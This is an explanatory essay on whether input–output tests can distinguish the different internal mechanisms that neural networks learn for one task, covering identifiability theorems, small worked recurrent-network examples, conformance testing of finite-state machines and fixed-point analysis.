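# Can behavioural tests tell apart different mechanisms that neural networks learn for the same task?

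## What does it mean to solve one task by different mechanisms?

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple computing units joined by connections, whose numerical strengths are called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network gives the wanted outputs for a set of example inputs. The procedure the network follows results from this adjustment rather than being written by a person, so two networks can score equally well after training but work quite differently inside. Someone who sees only their outputs is in roughly the position of a psychologist who watches people answer questions to learn how they arrive at the answers.

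A network's *behaviour* is what it outputs for given inputs, regardless of its internal states. A *mechanism* is the internal process, described at a stated level of detail, by which the network turns inputs into outputs. A *behavioural test* chooses inputs and records only the outputs. The *input–output map* is the complete function from every possible input to the network's output. For most networks of interest, no test can cover the whole map, and equal performance on a task concerns an even smaller part of it, which consists of the training inputs and others like them.

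Much of the clearest work on the question uses recurrent networks, in which the internal state at each step depends on the previous state and the current input. The state is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. In the simplest type that Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained, the state h and the output y follow

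h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + B u(t) + b), y(t) = C h(t) + c.

Here u is the input, the matrices W, B and C hold the weights, b and c are constant offsets, and tanh keeps each unit's activity between −1 and 1. The matrix W feeds the state h back into itself, which gives the network a memory. In one of their tasks, the network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart and must produce a third after an equal interval. The network receives no input signal while it waits, so it has to store the elapsed time in h.

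Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. The program computes the error between the network's outputs and the correct ones, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Turner and colleagues used 512 example trials per task and stopped once the mean squared error reached 0.0001. That error depends on h only through y, so any internal arrangement that produces the right outputs scores equally well.

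### Weights, dynamics and algorithm

Two networks trained from different seeds will almost never have the same weights, but some differences in weights have no effect on the output. For example, one can swap units 3 and 7 along with all their connections. In general, a permutation Π of the units turns W into ΠWΠᵀ, B into ΠB, b into Πb and C into CΠᵀ. The state becomes Πh at every step, which is the same numbers in a different order, and the output stays the same for every input. A network with 20 units has 20! such versions, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), one can also reverse the sign of a unit's activity, its offset and all the weights into and out of it without changing the output. None of these changes alters the mechanism in any ordinary sense, and for some classes of network, the complete input–output map provably determines the weights up to such changes.

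Networks can also differ in their dynamics, which is how the state changes over time, or in their representation, which is how the state encodes the quantities the task requires. A state may settle at a fixed point, where it stays as long as the input is constant, or cycle repeatedly through a closed loop of states, called a limit cycle. One network might store a remembered number in the position of a fixed point and another in the size of an oscillation, and renumbering the units of the first would not turn it into the second.

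An algorithm is more abstract still. It is the sequence of operations a network carries out, described without mentioning units or trajectories. If the two networks just imagined both store the first number, wait, and subtract it from the second, they run the same algorithm with different dynamics. Cognitive scientists have used similar levels of description for decades. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, recalls David Marr's three levels of cognitive theory and the parallel schemes of Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson. Marr's top level concerns what a system computes, and differences in weights, dynamics and algorithm all lie below it.

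Turner and colleagues remark that studies comparing artificial with biological networks seldom define "solution" or "mechanism". They treat two solutions as different if these differ qualitatively either in their activity on the training trials or in their responses to inputs outside the training range. This rule works for charting variety, but because either difference is enough, it doesn't establish whether a behavioural difference reliably indicates an internal one.

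### Equifinality, degeneracy and underdetermination

Biologists encountered a similar problem in embryos. A normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two fused eggs, and the German biologist Hans Driesch concluded that some soul-like factor must steer development towards its goal. In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) called this phenomenon equifinality and offered a physical explanation. The final state of a closed system depends on its initial state, but an open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings, can reach a steady state that does not. For example, if a substance flows in at a constant rate E and breaks down at a rate k times its quantity Q, then Q approaches E/k whatever its initial value. More generally, he defined a system as equifinal in certain quantities if changing their initial values does not change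 the values they approach as time goes to infinity. The chapter containing this definition goes back to a German article of 1940, according to the bibliography in Monoskop's *Ludwig von Bertalanffy*.

Equifinality means something rather different in hydrology. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, applies the word to models of rivers and catchments, where many model structures and parameter settings fit the same measurements acceptably. He points to an older use in the study of landforms, where similar hills can result from different processes and histories, and a geologist may not be able to identify which from a hill's shape alone. Adding detail to a model so that it can express rival hypotheses about the processes tends to make the problem worse, because there is usually no extra data to constrain the extra parameters.

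Von Bertalanffy applied the term equifinality to a single end state reached from many starting points, and Beven applied it to many descriptions of a single catchment. Trained networks partly resemble both cases. Different seeds lead to the same performance, much as different eggs develop into a sea urchin, but the trained networks may still differ internally, whereas the sea urchins are assumed not to. For networks, equifinality therefore means reaching the same end result by different routes or with different internal arrangements. *Solution degeneracy* is the resulting variation in weights, dynamics or untrained behaviour among networks that perform a task equally well.

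*Underdetermination* means that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Underdetermination and degeneracy can each occur without the other. Two networks may work quite differently, but their outputs may differ on the first unfamiliar input. Conversely, several accounts of how a single network works may explain its recorded outputs equally well. Some of the ambiguity Beven describes also comes from measurement error, which by his account would leave even a mathematically perfect model with acceptable rivals. Researchers can record a network's outputs exactly and as often as they like, so for networks the ambiguity has to come from the inputs nobody tried and from whatever the outputs don't show.

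### When do two systems do the same thing in the same way?

Pylyshyn distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input–output map, and strongly equivalent if they also produce it by the same process. Arithmetic is a standard example. Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?* that a computer adds with binary operations that nobody learns in school. A machine that adds correctly is therefore not a model of how a child gets the answer. Equal scores on a finite test do not establish even weak equivalence, which requires the same output for every possible input.

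The same notes describe a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer sequence. A device that imitates this would be easy to build but would reveal almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". It would disappear if the box were given French or German words to send. Pylyshyn concludes that regularities seen in one setting may reflect the material being processed rather than the mechanism processing it. The example is also mildly encouraging for behavioural tests, because changing the input is enough to expose the mistake of attributing the regularity to the box.

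Strong equivalence requires two systems to use "the same process", which has no meaning until someone specifies how finely to divide the process into steps. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, calls this the choice of a level of aggregation. Steps that are too coarse hide the processing of interest, while steps that are too fine obscure its regularities. He requires a description detailed enough to show every representational state, with no such states hidden within its basic operations. Evidence of an intermediate representational state therefore proves that an operation is not basic, but failure to find one proves little because a better experiment might find it. He also holds that no description is neutral, because every algorithm presupposes some set of basic operations.

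Pylyshyn thinks outputs alone can sometimes bear on strong equivalence. One of his examples is BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction that its makers based entirely on the mistakes children make. To account for what look like random slips, they had to postulate a large number of detailed rules and subprocesses. He also gives weight to reaction times. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* examines the evidence cognitive scientists use to choose between rival computational models, but concludes that none of it is relevant unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state, and that procedures therefore have to be studied together with brains. The two positions are closer than they look, because any inference from errors to rules needs some assumption about which basic operations are available, and the dispute is largely over where a researcher may get that assumption.

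In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no general definition can settle whether any two programs express the same algorithm, even for ordinary step-by-step programs. The logician Richard Shore had posed finding such a definition as an open problem. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 48 and 18, the usual textbook version computes the remainders 12, 6 and 0, and returns 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, giving 30, 12, 6 and 6 before it stops at the same answer. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", though the second is slower and doesn't require knowing how to divide. A third variant, which also goes by that name, uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 48 is 6 away from 54, a multiple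 of 18, this variant goes straight to 6 without computing 12.

Whether two algorithms count as the same depends on purpose as well as opinion. A difference in memory use may be decisive on a small device but only an implementation detail on a large one. Treating sameness as an equivalence relation also raises a logical problem, because such a relation must be transitive: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues consider sorting exam papers by dividing them into stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort when each stack holds one paper and insertion sort when there is only one stack, and everyone regards those as different algorithms. Yet changing the stack size a little at a time produces a chain of versions from one to the other, and no reasonable person would insist that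 the algorithm had changed at any particular step.

Some cases are clear despite the vague boundaries, but the argument implies that every verdict depends on a purpose. This applies even to the renumbering of units. Blass and colleagues observe that renaming the variables in a program normally changes nothing, but extremely long names can crash the compiler. Likewise, the numbering of units matters to someone who wants to average the weights of two networks. A statement that two networks do or do not share a mechanism therefore has a definite truth value only at a chosen level of description.

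### A network with two units

A very small case makes these distinctions exact. Turner and colleagues analyse a network of two units with no tanh and no input after the start, so that x(t+1) = Wx(t). It begins at x(0) = (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at step 2. If W has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), success requires

a² + bc = 0 and c(a + d) = 1.

These are two equations for four unknowns, which leaves a two-parameter family of perfect solutions. Consider three of them:

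- P is a rotation by 45 degrees, with rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707).
- Q is −P, the same matrix with every sign reversed.
- R has rows (0.471, −0.471) and (0.471, 1.650).

| Step | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | (−0.707, −0.707) | (0.471, 0.471) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, −0.707) | (−0.471, 1.650) |
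| 4 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2.5) |

The trained test reads the state at step 2, and all three networks pass it without error. More repetitions of it would add nothing.

Running the networks longer and reading them at step 4 distinguishes R from the others. The difference then grows, because R scales one direction by about 1.41 and another by about 0.71 at every step, while P only rotates. At step 10, P is back at (0, 1) and R is near (−10.6, 21.3). Starting the networks at (0, 1) and reading them two steps later would distinguish R equally well, since they are all at (0, 1) at step 2 of the original run.

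Neither change helps us tell P and Q apart. P² and Q² are identical, so the two networks agree at every even step from every starting state. We can tell them apart only with a finer reading that includes an odd step. The difference is real. P turns the state by 45 degrees per step and Q by 225, and no renumbering of units or change of coordinates converts one into the other, because their eigenvalues (the numbers that fix how a matrix turns and stretches) differ.

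Turner and colleagues explain where such twins come from. The task fixes only the first column of W². A network that applied one matrix once could have any two numbers in the second column, so its solutions would form a continuous plane. A recurrent network applies the same W twice, so W must be a real square root of the whole matrix. If the eigenvalues of W² form a complex pair, as for P and Q, there are two such roots. If they are positive and distinct, as for R, there are four, so three others match R at every even step. If W² is invertible and has negative eigenvalues, there are none. Turner and colleagues trained networks from random starting weights and found solutions in both of the permitted regions, so training does reach the separate branches.

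Whether P and Q have the same mechanism depends on how many steps we describe at a time. Over two steps, both perform a quarter turn, so they are indistinguishable. They differ when described one step at a time, just as repeated subtraction in Euclid's algorithm differs from taking the remainder in one step. The level of description also determines what counts as a behavioural test. If the network's output is its state at every step, the state at step 1 is part of its behaviour, and a behavioural test can tell P from Q. If the output is the state at even steps only, P and Q have the same input–output map, and reading the state at step 1 means looking inside the network.

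## Can input–output tests fix the mechanism in principle?

Behavioural tests can reveal at most a network's complete input–output map. If two mechanisms produce the same map, no choice of tests can tell them apart. How much the map reveals about the mechanism depends first on whether the units are linear.

### Linear networks

Take a recurrent network with no tanh, which starts at x = 0 and follows

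x(t) = W x(t−1) + B u(t), y(t) = C x(t).

Now choose any invertible matrix T and describe the state in new coordinates x′, where x = Tx′. The network with weights

W′ = T⁻¹WT, B′ = T⁻¹B, C′ = CT

gives the same output for every input. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, start from the classical converse: apart from degenerate cases, two linear networks with the same map always differ by such a change of variables. A linear network with n units therefore belongs to a family with n² free parameters, one for each entry of T.

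For example, two networks with two units each can be wired differently and still behave identically. In the first network, the units are not connected to each other. One keeps 0.9 of its activity at each step and the other keeps 0.5. Their input weights are 1 and 2, and their output weights are 2 and 1. In the second network, W has the rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), the input weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the output weights are 3 and 1. Given a single pulse of size 1, both networks output 4, 2.8, 2.12 and 1.708 over the first four steps, and their outputs also match for every other input. A wiring diagram would show two separate memories in the first network and two coupled units in the second, but no behavioural test can distinguish the two networks.

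W and T⁻¹WT have the same eigenvalues, here 0.9 and 0.5, so behaviour determines how fast the state decays or rotates, though not which units produce that change. For linear networks, the complete input–output map therefore determines the dynamics up to a choice of coordinates, but it doesn't determine the wiring.

### What a nonlinear unit adds

With the tanh back in place, the two networks give different outputs at the first step. A pulse of size 1 now gives 2.487 from the first network and 2.253 from the second. This happens because the change of variables mixes the two units, and applying tanh to a mixture isn't the same as mixing two tanh values.

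Albertini and Sontag turned this observation into a theorem. Their main model runs in continuous time, with ẋ for the rate of change of the state:

ẋ = −x + σ(Wx + Bu), y = Cx, x(0) = 0.

The function σ, which acts on each unit separately, must be smooth, with σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0, σ″(0) = 0 and at least one nonzero derivative of order higher than two at zero. The function tanh meets all of these requirements. For an odd σ such as tanh, the weights must satisfy four conditions:

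- Every entry of B is nonzero, so every input reaches every unit directly.
- For any two units, at least one input has weights into them of different absolute size.
- The matrix [B, WB, …, Wⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n (control theorists call the network controllable).
- The matrix that stacks C, CW, …, CWⁿ⁻¹ has rank n (the network is observable).

These conditions fail only where certain polynomials in the weights equal zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy them with probability one. If two networks that satisfy them give the same output for every input, they have the same number of units, and their weights differ only by a reordering of the units and sign reversals at some of them. If σ is not odd, the weights differ only by a reordering.

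The proof starts from the linear theory, because the networks behave almost linearly for very small inputs. Two networks with the same input–output map must therefore have weights related by some matrix T. Larger inputs then require σ(T⁻¹Bu) = T⁻¹σ(Bu) for every u, so applying T⁻¹ before or after the nonlinearity must give the same result. Given the conditions on B, this is true only if T does no more than reorder units and flip their signs.

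A single unit without feedback is enough to show how the nonlinearity does its work. Albertini and Sontag compare ẋ = σ(bu), y = cx with a second network of the same form whose weights are b′ and c′. The first one's output is

y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ c σ(b u(s)) ds,

so holding the input at a constant value μ makes the output grow at the rate cσ(bμ). If the two networks agree on every input, then

cσ(bμ) = c′σ(b′μ) for every real number μ.

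Differentiating both sides once with respect to μ and setting μ = 0 gives cb = c′b′, since σ′(0) is not zero. The third derivative at μ = 0 gives cb³ = c′b′³, provided that σ‴(0) is not zero either. If cb ≠ 0, dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′². So either b′ = b and c′ = c, or b′ = −b and c′ = −c, which gives the same function when σ is odd.

If σ is linear, the third derivative is zero and only the condition cb = c′b′ remains. The pairs b = 1, c = 2 and b = 2, c = 1 satisfy it. With tanh, they fail the second equation, because cb³ is 2 for the first pair and 8 for the second. A unit with a larger input weight saturates at smaller inputs, so the curvature of the output reveals the difference.

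A single input signal of any duration, however short, can distinguish all the networks in the class at once if σ is analytic (its Taylor series at each point reproduces it nearby) and has a bounded derivative. Almost any signal will do, and Albertini and Sontag say that in theory the response to a "random" input suffices. They give no procedure for computing the weights from that response.

Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* reaches the same conclusion for networks that run in steps. Starting from rest, a single input u produces the output Cσ(Bu), which is a weighted sum of curves. Only one set of curves can add up to that sum if every unit has at least one nonzero input weight, no two units have input weights that are equal or exactly opposite, and every unit has some effect on the output. The first step then determines B and C. Longer sequences determine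 W, provided that the inputs can drive the state in every direction. This result requires a stronger condition on σ, which must be odd with infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero. Among analytic odd functions, this excludes polynomials.

Mathematicians have since extended the result to other architectures. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) concerns feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the units once, with units that output max(0, z). In these networks, the input–output map can fix generic weights up to reordering and positive scaling. The scaling remains open because doubling everything that enters such a unit and halving what leaves it has no effect. For generic polynomial activations of high enough degree, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves that the map fixes the weights up to reordering if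 and only if no unit is inactive or redundant. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) studies attention, the operation by which language models combine information from different positions in a text. It gives the exact order of derivatives at zero input needed to determine the signs that lower orders leave open, much as the third derivative does for a single unit. With one order fewer, a network with flipped signs can match every coefficient and still compute a different function.

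These theorems imply that if two networks meet the conditions and differ in more than the order and signs of their units, some input makes their outputs differ. An input–output test could therefore in principle detect any difference in dynamics or algorithm between two such networks. However, the theorems don't specify which input to test or how large the difference in outputs will be, and they hold only under conditions that real tests often don't meet.

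### Where the theorem stops applying

Consider redundant units first. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studied feed-forward networks with one layer of h tanh units,

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

Such a network is reducible if a unit has aᵢ = 0 and so has no effect, if a unit has bᵢ = 0 and so only adds a constant, or if two units have values of (b, c) that are equal or exactly opposite. Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that these are exactly the cases in which fewer units could compute the same function. For example, two units that each compute tanh(x) can together produce f(x) = 3 tanh(x) with output weights of 1 and 2, or of 100 and −97. No input distinguishes the two networks, but silencing the second unit leaves tanh(x) in the first network and 100 tanh(x) in the second.

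The equivalent weights of an irreducible network are isolated points, but Farrugia-Roberts proves that those of a reducible network form a connected set, so one can move continuously between any two without changing the function. A spare unit makes this possible. While its output weight is zero, one can give it the input weight and offset of a working unit, then raise its output weight while lowering the working unit's. If half the units would suffice for the function, at most seven straight segments connect any two equivalent sets of weights.

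The uniqueness theorems can set these cases aside because random weights are never exactly reducible. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour reducible networks because they are simpler solutions. In recurrent networks, the rank conditions exclude similar cases, in which part of the state never influences the output. The network may carry out any computation in that part, and even the complete input–output map would not reveal it.

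Restricted inputs cause a different difficulty. In the single-unit derivation, μ ranges over all real numbers, but an experimenter who can only switch the input between off and a height of 1 learns only the rate c tanh(b). The pairs b = 1, c = 2 and b = 2, c = 1.58 both give 1.523, as do infinitely many other pairs. An input of 0.5 would separate these two, with rates of 0.92 and 1.20. In a network with feedback, on–off pulses may reveal more, because the activity of other units varies the total input to each one. But the proofs assume that the experimenter can choose the input values freely and that the units have no constant offsets. The networks of Turner and colleagues have such offsets, each of which acts like an extra input fixed at 1.

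The theorem also requires the outputs to be exactly equal, and close agreement implies much less. For example, tanh should separate the pairs b = 1, c = 2 and b = 2, c = 1, but if the experimenter holds the input at 0.1 for one unit of time, the outputs are 0.1993 and 0.1974. The squared difference is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, far below the mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ at which Turner and colleagues stopped training. The two-unit networks compared earlier are even harder to separate, because with a pulse of 0.1 instead of 1, their first outputs are 0.39671 and 0.39670. Albertini and Sontag list the effect of noise and the number of samples needed as open problems.

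A network's input–output function determines its internal structure, but networks trained on the same task can still differ internally because training only makes their errors small on the training trials, without making their functions equal.

The theorem compares only networks built to the same formula. Albertini and Sontag relax this slightly by allowing the two networks to have different, unknown activation functions that meet similar conditions. The input–output map then still fixes the weights and the functions up to four scaling constants. However, both networks must consist of units that pass weighted sums through such a function. Neither result covers systems with a different architecture, which may produce the same behaviour.

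### A loop and a chain with the same outputs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built an exact pair of this sort from units that are either on or off. The first system is a recurrent network of four units, each of which takes the other three as inputs. At every update, each unit computes whether an odd number of its inputs are on, and the four units get this right with fixed probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second system is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. In both systems the input is the initial state of unit 1. The output is the state of unit 1 in the recurrent network, or unit 3 in the chain, two updates later.

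To see why the outputs match, write +1 for off and −1 for on, so that parity becomes multiplication. Each unit's new value is the product of the other three values and a noise term Z, which is −1 when the unit makes a mistake. After two updates,

S₁(2) = Z₁(2) Z₂(1) Z₃(1) Z₄(1) · S₁(0)³ · [S₂(0) S₃(0) S₄(0)]².

The squared factors equal 1, and S₁(0)³ equals S₁(0), so the output is the input times noise, whatever the other units' starting states. The noise in a unit with reliability p averages 2p − 1, so the combined noise averages 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155, and the output equals the input 57.8% of the time. In the chain, the noise in each of the two copying steps averages 0.394. These averages also multiply to 0.155, so the chain's output equals its input 57.8% of the time too.

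The match holds only at this delay. He and colleagues also compared the systems after one update, reading the chain at unit 2, and after three updates, reading it at unit 4. Over all 16 starting states, the largest difference in the probability of an output was 0.477 after one update and 0.074 after three.

A stricter behavioural test would keep unit 3 as the chain's output throughout and set only the input, leaving the other units to start at random. The same algebra gives how often the output then equals the input:

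| Updates after the input | Recurrent network | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 50% |

Under this restriction, the systems still look alike at delays of one and three updates, but differ slightly at four. In the recurrent network, the signal returns to unit 1 every second update, a little weaker each time. In the chain, it passes through unit 3 once and then disappears. The difference is clearer when the output is recorded twice in the same run. The second and fourth outputs agree 57.8% of the time in the recurrent network and 50% of the time in the chain.

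Outputs at other delays separate this pair, but they don't settle in general whether a system contains a loop, because He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward counterpart for any chosen number of updates, T. The counterpart has T + 1 copies of the original's units, one layer for each moment, and each layer after the first computes from the previous layer what the original network would have computed at that update. The last layer has the same output probabilities as the original at time T. Testing at a later time distinguishes this counterpart from the original, but a larger one matches the original at that time too.

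### The price of evidence

He and colleagues also worked out how many trials a claim about mechanism requires, using a measure they also apply to circuits in language models. Let θ be the mechanism, described by the probabilities of its next state given its current one. A claim has the form F(θ) > c. For the parity network, F is integrated information, a quantity from one theory of consciousness. It measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and future states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. Integrated information is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. An experiment consists of actions, each of which sets something and records something, and the experimenter spends a fraction wₐ of the trials on each action a.

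For every action, compare the outcome probabilities Pₐ(θ) under the true mechanism with those under a rival θ′ for which the claim is false. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average amount by which one trial raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true mechanism. The information distance is then

D*(θ) = max over w of [ inf over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

This is the evidence per trial against the hardest rival to exclude, when the experimenter divides the trials optimally.

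Suppose the experimenter wants a rule that leads them to accept a false claim with probability at most α. If D* is positive, any such rule that is also certain to eventually lead them to the true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. He and colleagues give a procedure that approaches this minimum as α shrinks and does not require knowing the mechanism beforehand. If D* is zero, any rule that meets the error limit leads the experimenter to accept the true claim with probability at most α (one time in twenty at the 5% level), however many trials they run.

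If an experimenter reads the parity network only at a delay of two updates, D* for the claim that the network is integrated is exactly zero, because the chain gives the same data. More trials at that delay add no evidence. If the chain is the only rival and the experimenter records the outputs at both two and four updates, D* is about 0.0121 per trial, and the minimum at α = 0.05 is about 250 trials. Reading the output at four updates alone gives only 0.00029 per trial, which raises the minimum to about 10,300. By comparison, He and colleagues find that reading one interior unit one step after the input gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that errs 10% of the time.

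D* is also zero if mechanisms for which the claim is false come arbitrarily close in their outputs to the true one, even if none matches it exactly. This is the problem of near equality again. Halving the gap between two output probabilities that are already close roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that every outcome has some chance of occurring under every mechanism. This does not hold for a deterministic network, where repeating an input adds no information. The tester's effort goes into finding an input for which two mechanisms give different outputs, and a single trial on that input is then enough to exclude one of them.

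### Finite tests and combination locks

Computer scientists have studied this search since the 1950s, using finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and the input together determine its output and next state. For example, a turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar. In conformance testing, the tester has the design of a machine and a sealed box, and must find out from inputs and outputs whether the box behaves as the design requires.

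If the box may contain any finite-state machine, no finite set of tests can establish that it behaves like the design. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) give a short proof in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. Let N be the length of the longest test. A machine that behaves exactly like the design for the first N inputs and differently afterwards passes every test. Longer tests only move the point at which the difference may begin.

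An upper limit on the number of states changes this. Lee and Yannakakis describe the usual assumptions in *Conformance Testing*. The design must have a path from every state to every other, and no two of its states may behave alike. The box must not change during the experiment, must accept the same inputs as the design and must have no more states. If a reset input also reliably returns the box to its starting state, the tester can check the states and transitions one by one. For each transition, the tester resets the box, leads it to the state where the transition begins, applies the input, and then applies a few sequences that tell the resulting state apart from all the others.

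A test must check each of the pn transitions in a design with n states and p possible inputs. Each transition may need up to n − 1 distinguishing sequences, and each run takes on the order of n inputs, so the whole test takes on the order of pn³ inputs. Lee and Yannakakis report that some machines require this many, up to a constant factor. With two possible inputs, the test takes on the order of 2,000 inputs for ten states and 2 million for a hundred.

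If the box can have no more states than the design, a box that passes is identical to the design except for the names of its states. Behaviour then determines the internal structure, much as it determines the weights in Albertini and Sontag's theorem, and for a similar reason, since a box without spare states cannot be arranged differently. If extra states are allowed, two states may do the same job, as redundant units do, and a complete test can establish only that the input–output map is right.

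Testing also takes much more work. If the box may have up to m states, the tester has to consider sequences of up to m − n further inputs from each of the design's n states, in case one leads to a state that the design lacks. With two possible inputs, each added input doubles the number of sequences. Vaandrager and Melse note that the work required by all the standard methods grows exponentially in m − n, and that in practice there is rarely a sensible way to keep m − n small, since one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states.

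Edward Moore's combination lock, from his 1956 paper on such experiments, shows that the growth is unavoidable. Suppose the design is a one-state machine that answers "locked" to every input. The box may contain this machine or a lock that answers "open" when the last ten binary digits match a secret code. The lock needs only ten states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to nine. A wrong digit doesn't always reset this count to zero. In the lock from the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, whose code is 0110, entering another 1 after the complete code leaves 01 as the last two digits, which match the first two digits of the code.

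Until someone enters the right code, the lock and the one-state machine give identical answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 codes, and every failed attempt excludes one. After 1,023 failures the box may still open on the last. If the tester resets the box before each attempt, trying every code takes 10,240 digits. Without resets the attempts can overlap, and a well-chosen stream of 1,033 digits contains every code exactly once. Either way, each extra digit in the code adds one state to the lock and doubles the number of codes. At a thousand codes per second, the search takes as long as this:

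| Digits in the code | States in the lock | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

The forty states of the last lock fit into six on-off memory units, so a very small change inside a machine can be undetectable by any practical behavioural test. Random tests also reveal little of the difference. Even the ten-digit lock agrees with the one-state machine on 99.9% of ten-digit inputs.

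A tester can replace the limit on the number of states with a different assumption. Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the box lies within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. The number of states this permits grows exponentially with k, so the class of possible boxes is much larger than before. They prove that two widely used families of tests catch every fault in this class, while three other well-known methods sometimes miss faults. The assumption suits ordinary programming errors, which tend to lie close to normal operation. It doesn't help with the ten-digit lock, because the last state before the lock opens is nine correct inputs from the start. k would have to be at least nine, and the size of the tests grows exponentially with k.

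The number of states a neural network can be in is limited, but the limit is too large to be useful. If a computer stores the activity of each of 20 units in 16 bits, the network can be in 2³²⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A single random input suffices in Albertini and Sontag's theorem, even though the lock requires an exhaustive search, because tanh never becomes completely flat. A tanh network with large weights can imitate the lock, but in exact arithmetic its output would differ very slightly from that of an always-locked network long before anyone entered the code, and the theorem relies on these small differences. On an actual computer, rounding can erase them. The value of tanh(20), for example, falls short of 1 by about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds away. If all the units of a lock-imitating network saturate in this way and its inputs are restricted to binary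 digits, it gives exactly the same outputs as an always-locked network until the right code arrives.

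## Do recurrent networks trained on one task learn different dynamics?

Unlike the combination locks and the parity network, which people designed to be hard to tell apart, trained networks learn their dynamics, so only experiments can show whether they learn different mechanisms for the same task. The experimenter first needs a way to work out how a given network operates. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) provides a method, and most of the studies below use it or a similar one.

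### Finding the states where a network stands still

Write the network's motion as ẋ = F(x), where x is the state and any input is constant. Sussillo and Barak look for states at which the motion stops or nearly stops. Their measure is

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

half the squared speed, which is zero exactly at the fixed points. A program starts from a state that the network passes through while performing the task, and adjusts that state to lower q until it reaches a minimum. It then repeats the search from many other states, since q can have many minima. Simply running the network forwards would be easier, but it leads only to stable fixed points, to which the state returns after a small push. Running it backwards leads only to points that repel the state in every direction. Neither procedure finds saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

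Near a fixed point x*, the motion is almost linear. A small displacement δ changes at the rate F′(x*)δ, where F′ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the displacement changes as e^(λt). If the real part of λ is negative, the state returns to the fixed point, and if it is positive, the state moves away. An imaginary part makes the state rotate. If λ is close to zero, the state hardly moves, which is useful for remembering a continuous quantity. (In a network that runs in steps, the boundary between stable and unstable is an eigenvalue of size 1.)

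Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a system of two variables:

ẋ₁ = (1 − x₁²)x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁/2 − x₂.

Both rates are zero at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). The rows of the Jacobian are (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1). At each outer point both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are stable. At the origin the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. A state that starts nearby moves towards the origin along one direction, leaves along the other, and ends at one of the outer points. The system can therefore store the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the saddle lies on the border between the two answers.

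A minimum of q need not be zero. In the system

ẋ₁ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂,

there are two fixed points when a is slightly negative and none when it is positive. For small positive a, however, q still has a minimum of a²/4 at (½, ½ + a/2). The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2, so the state quickly falls onto a line and then creeps along it. Such a slow point can delay a response or hold a memory for a while, even though the system has no fixed point at all.

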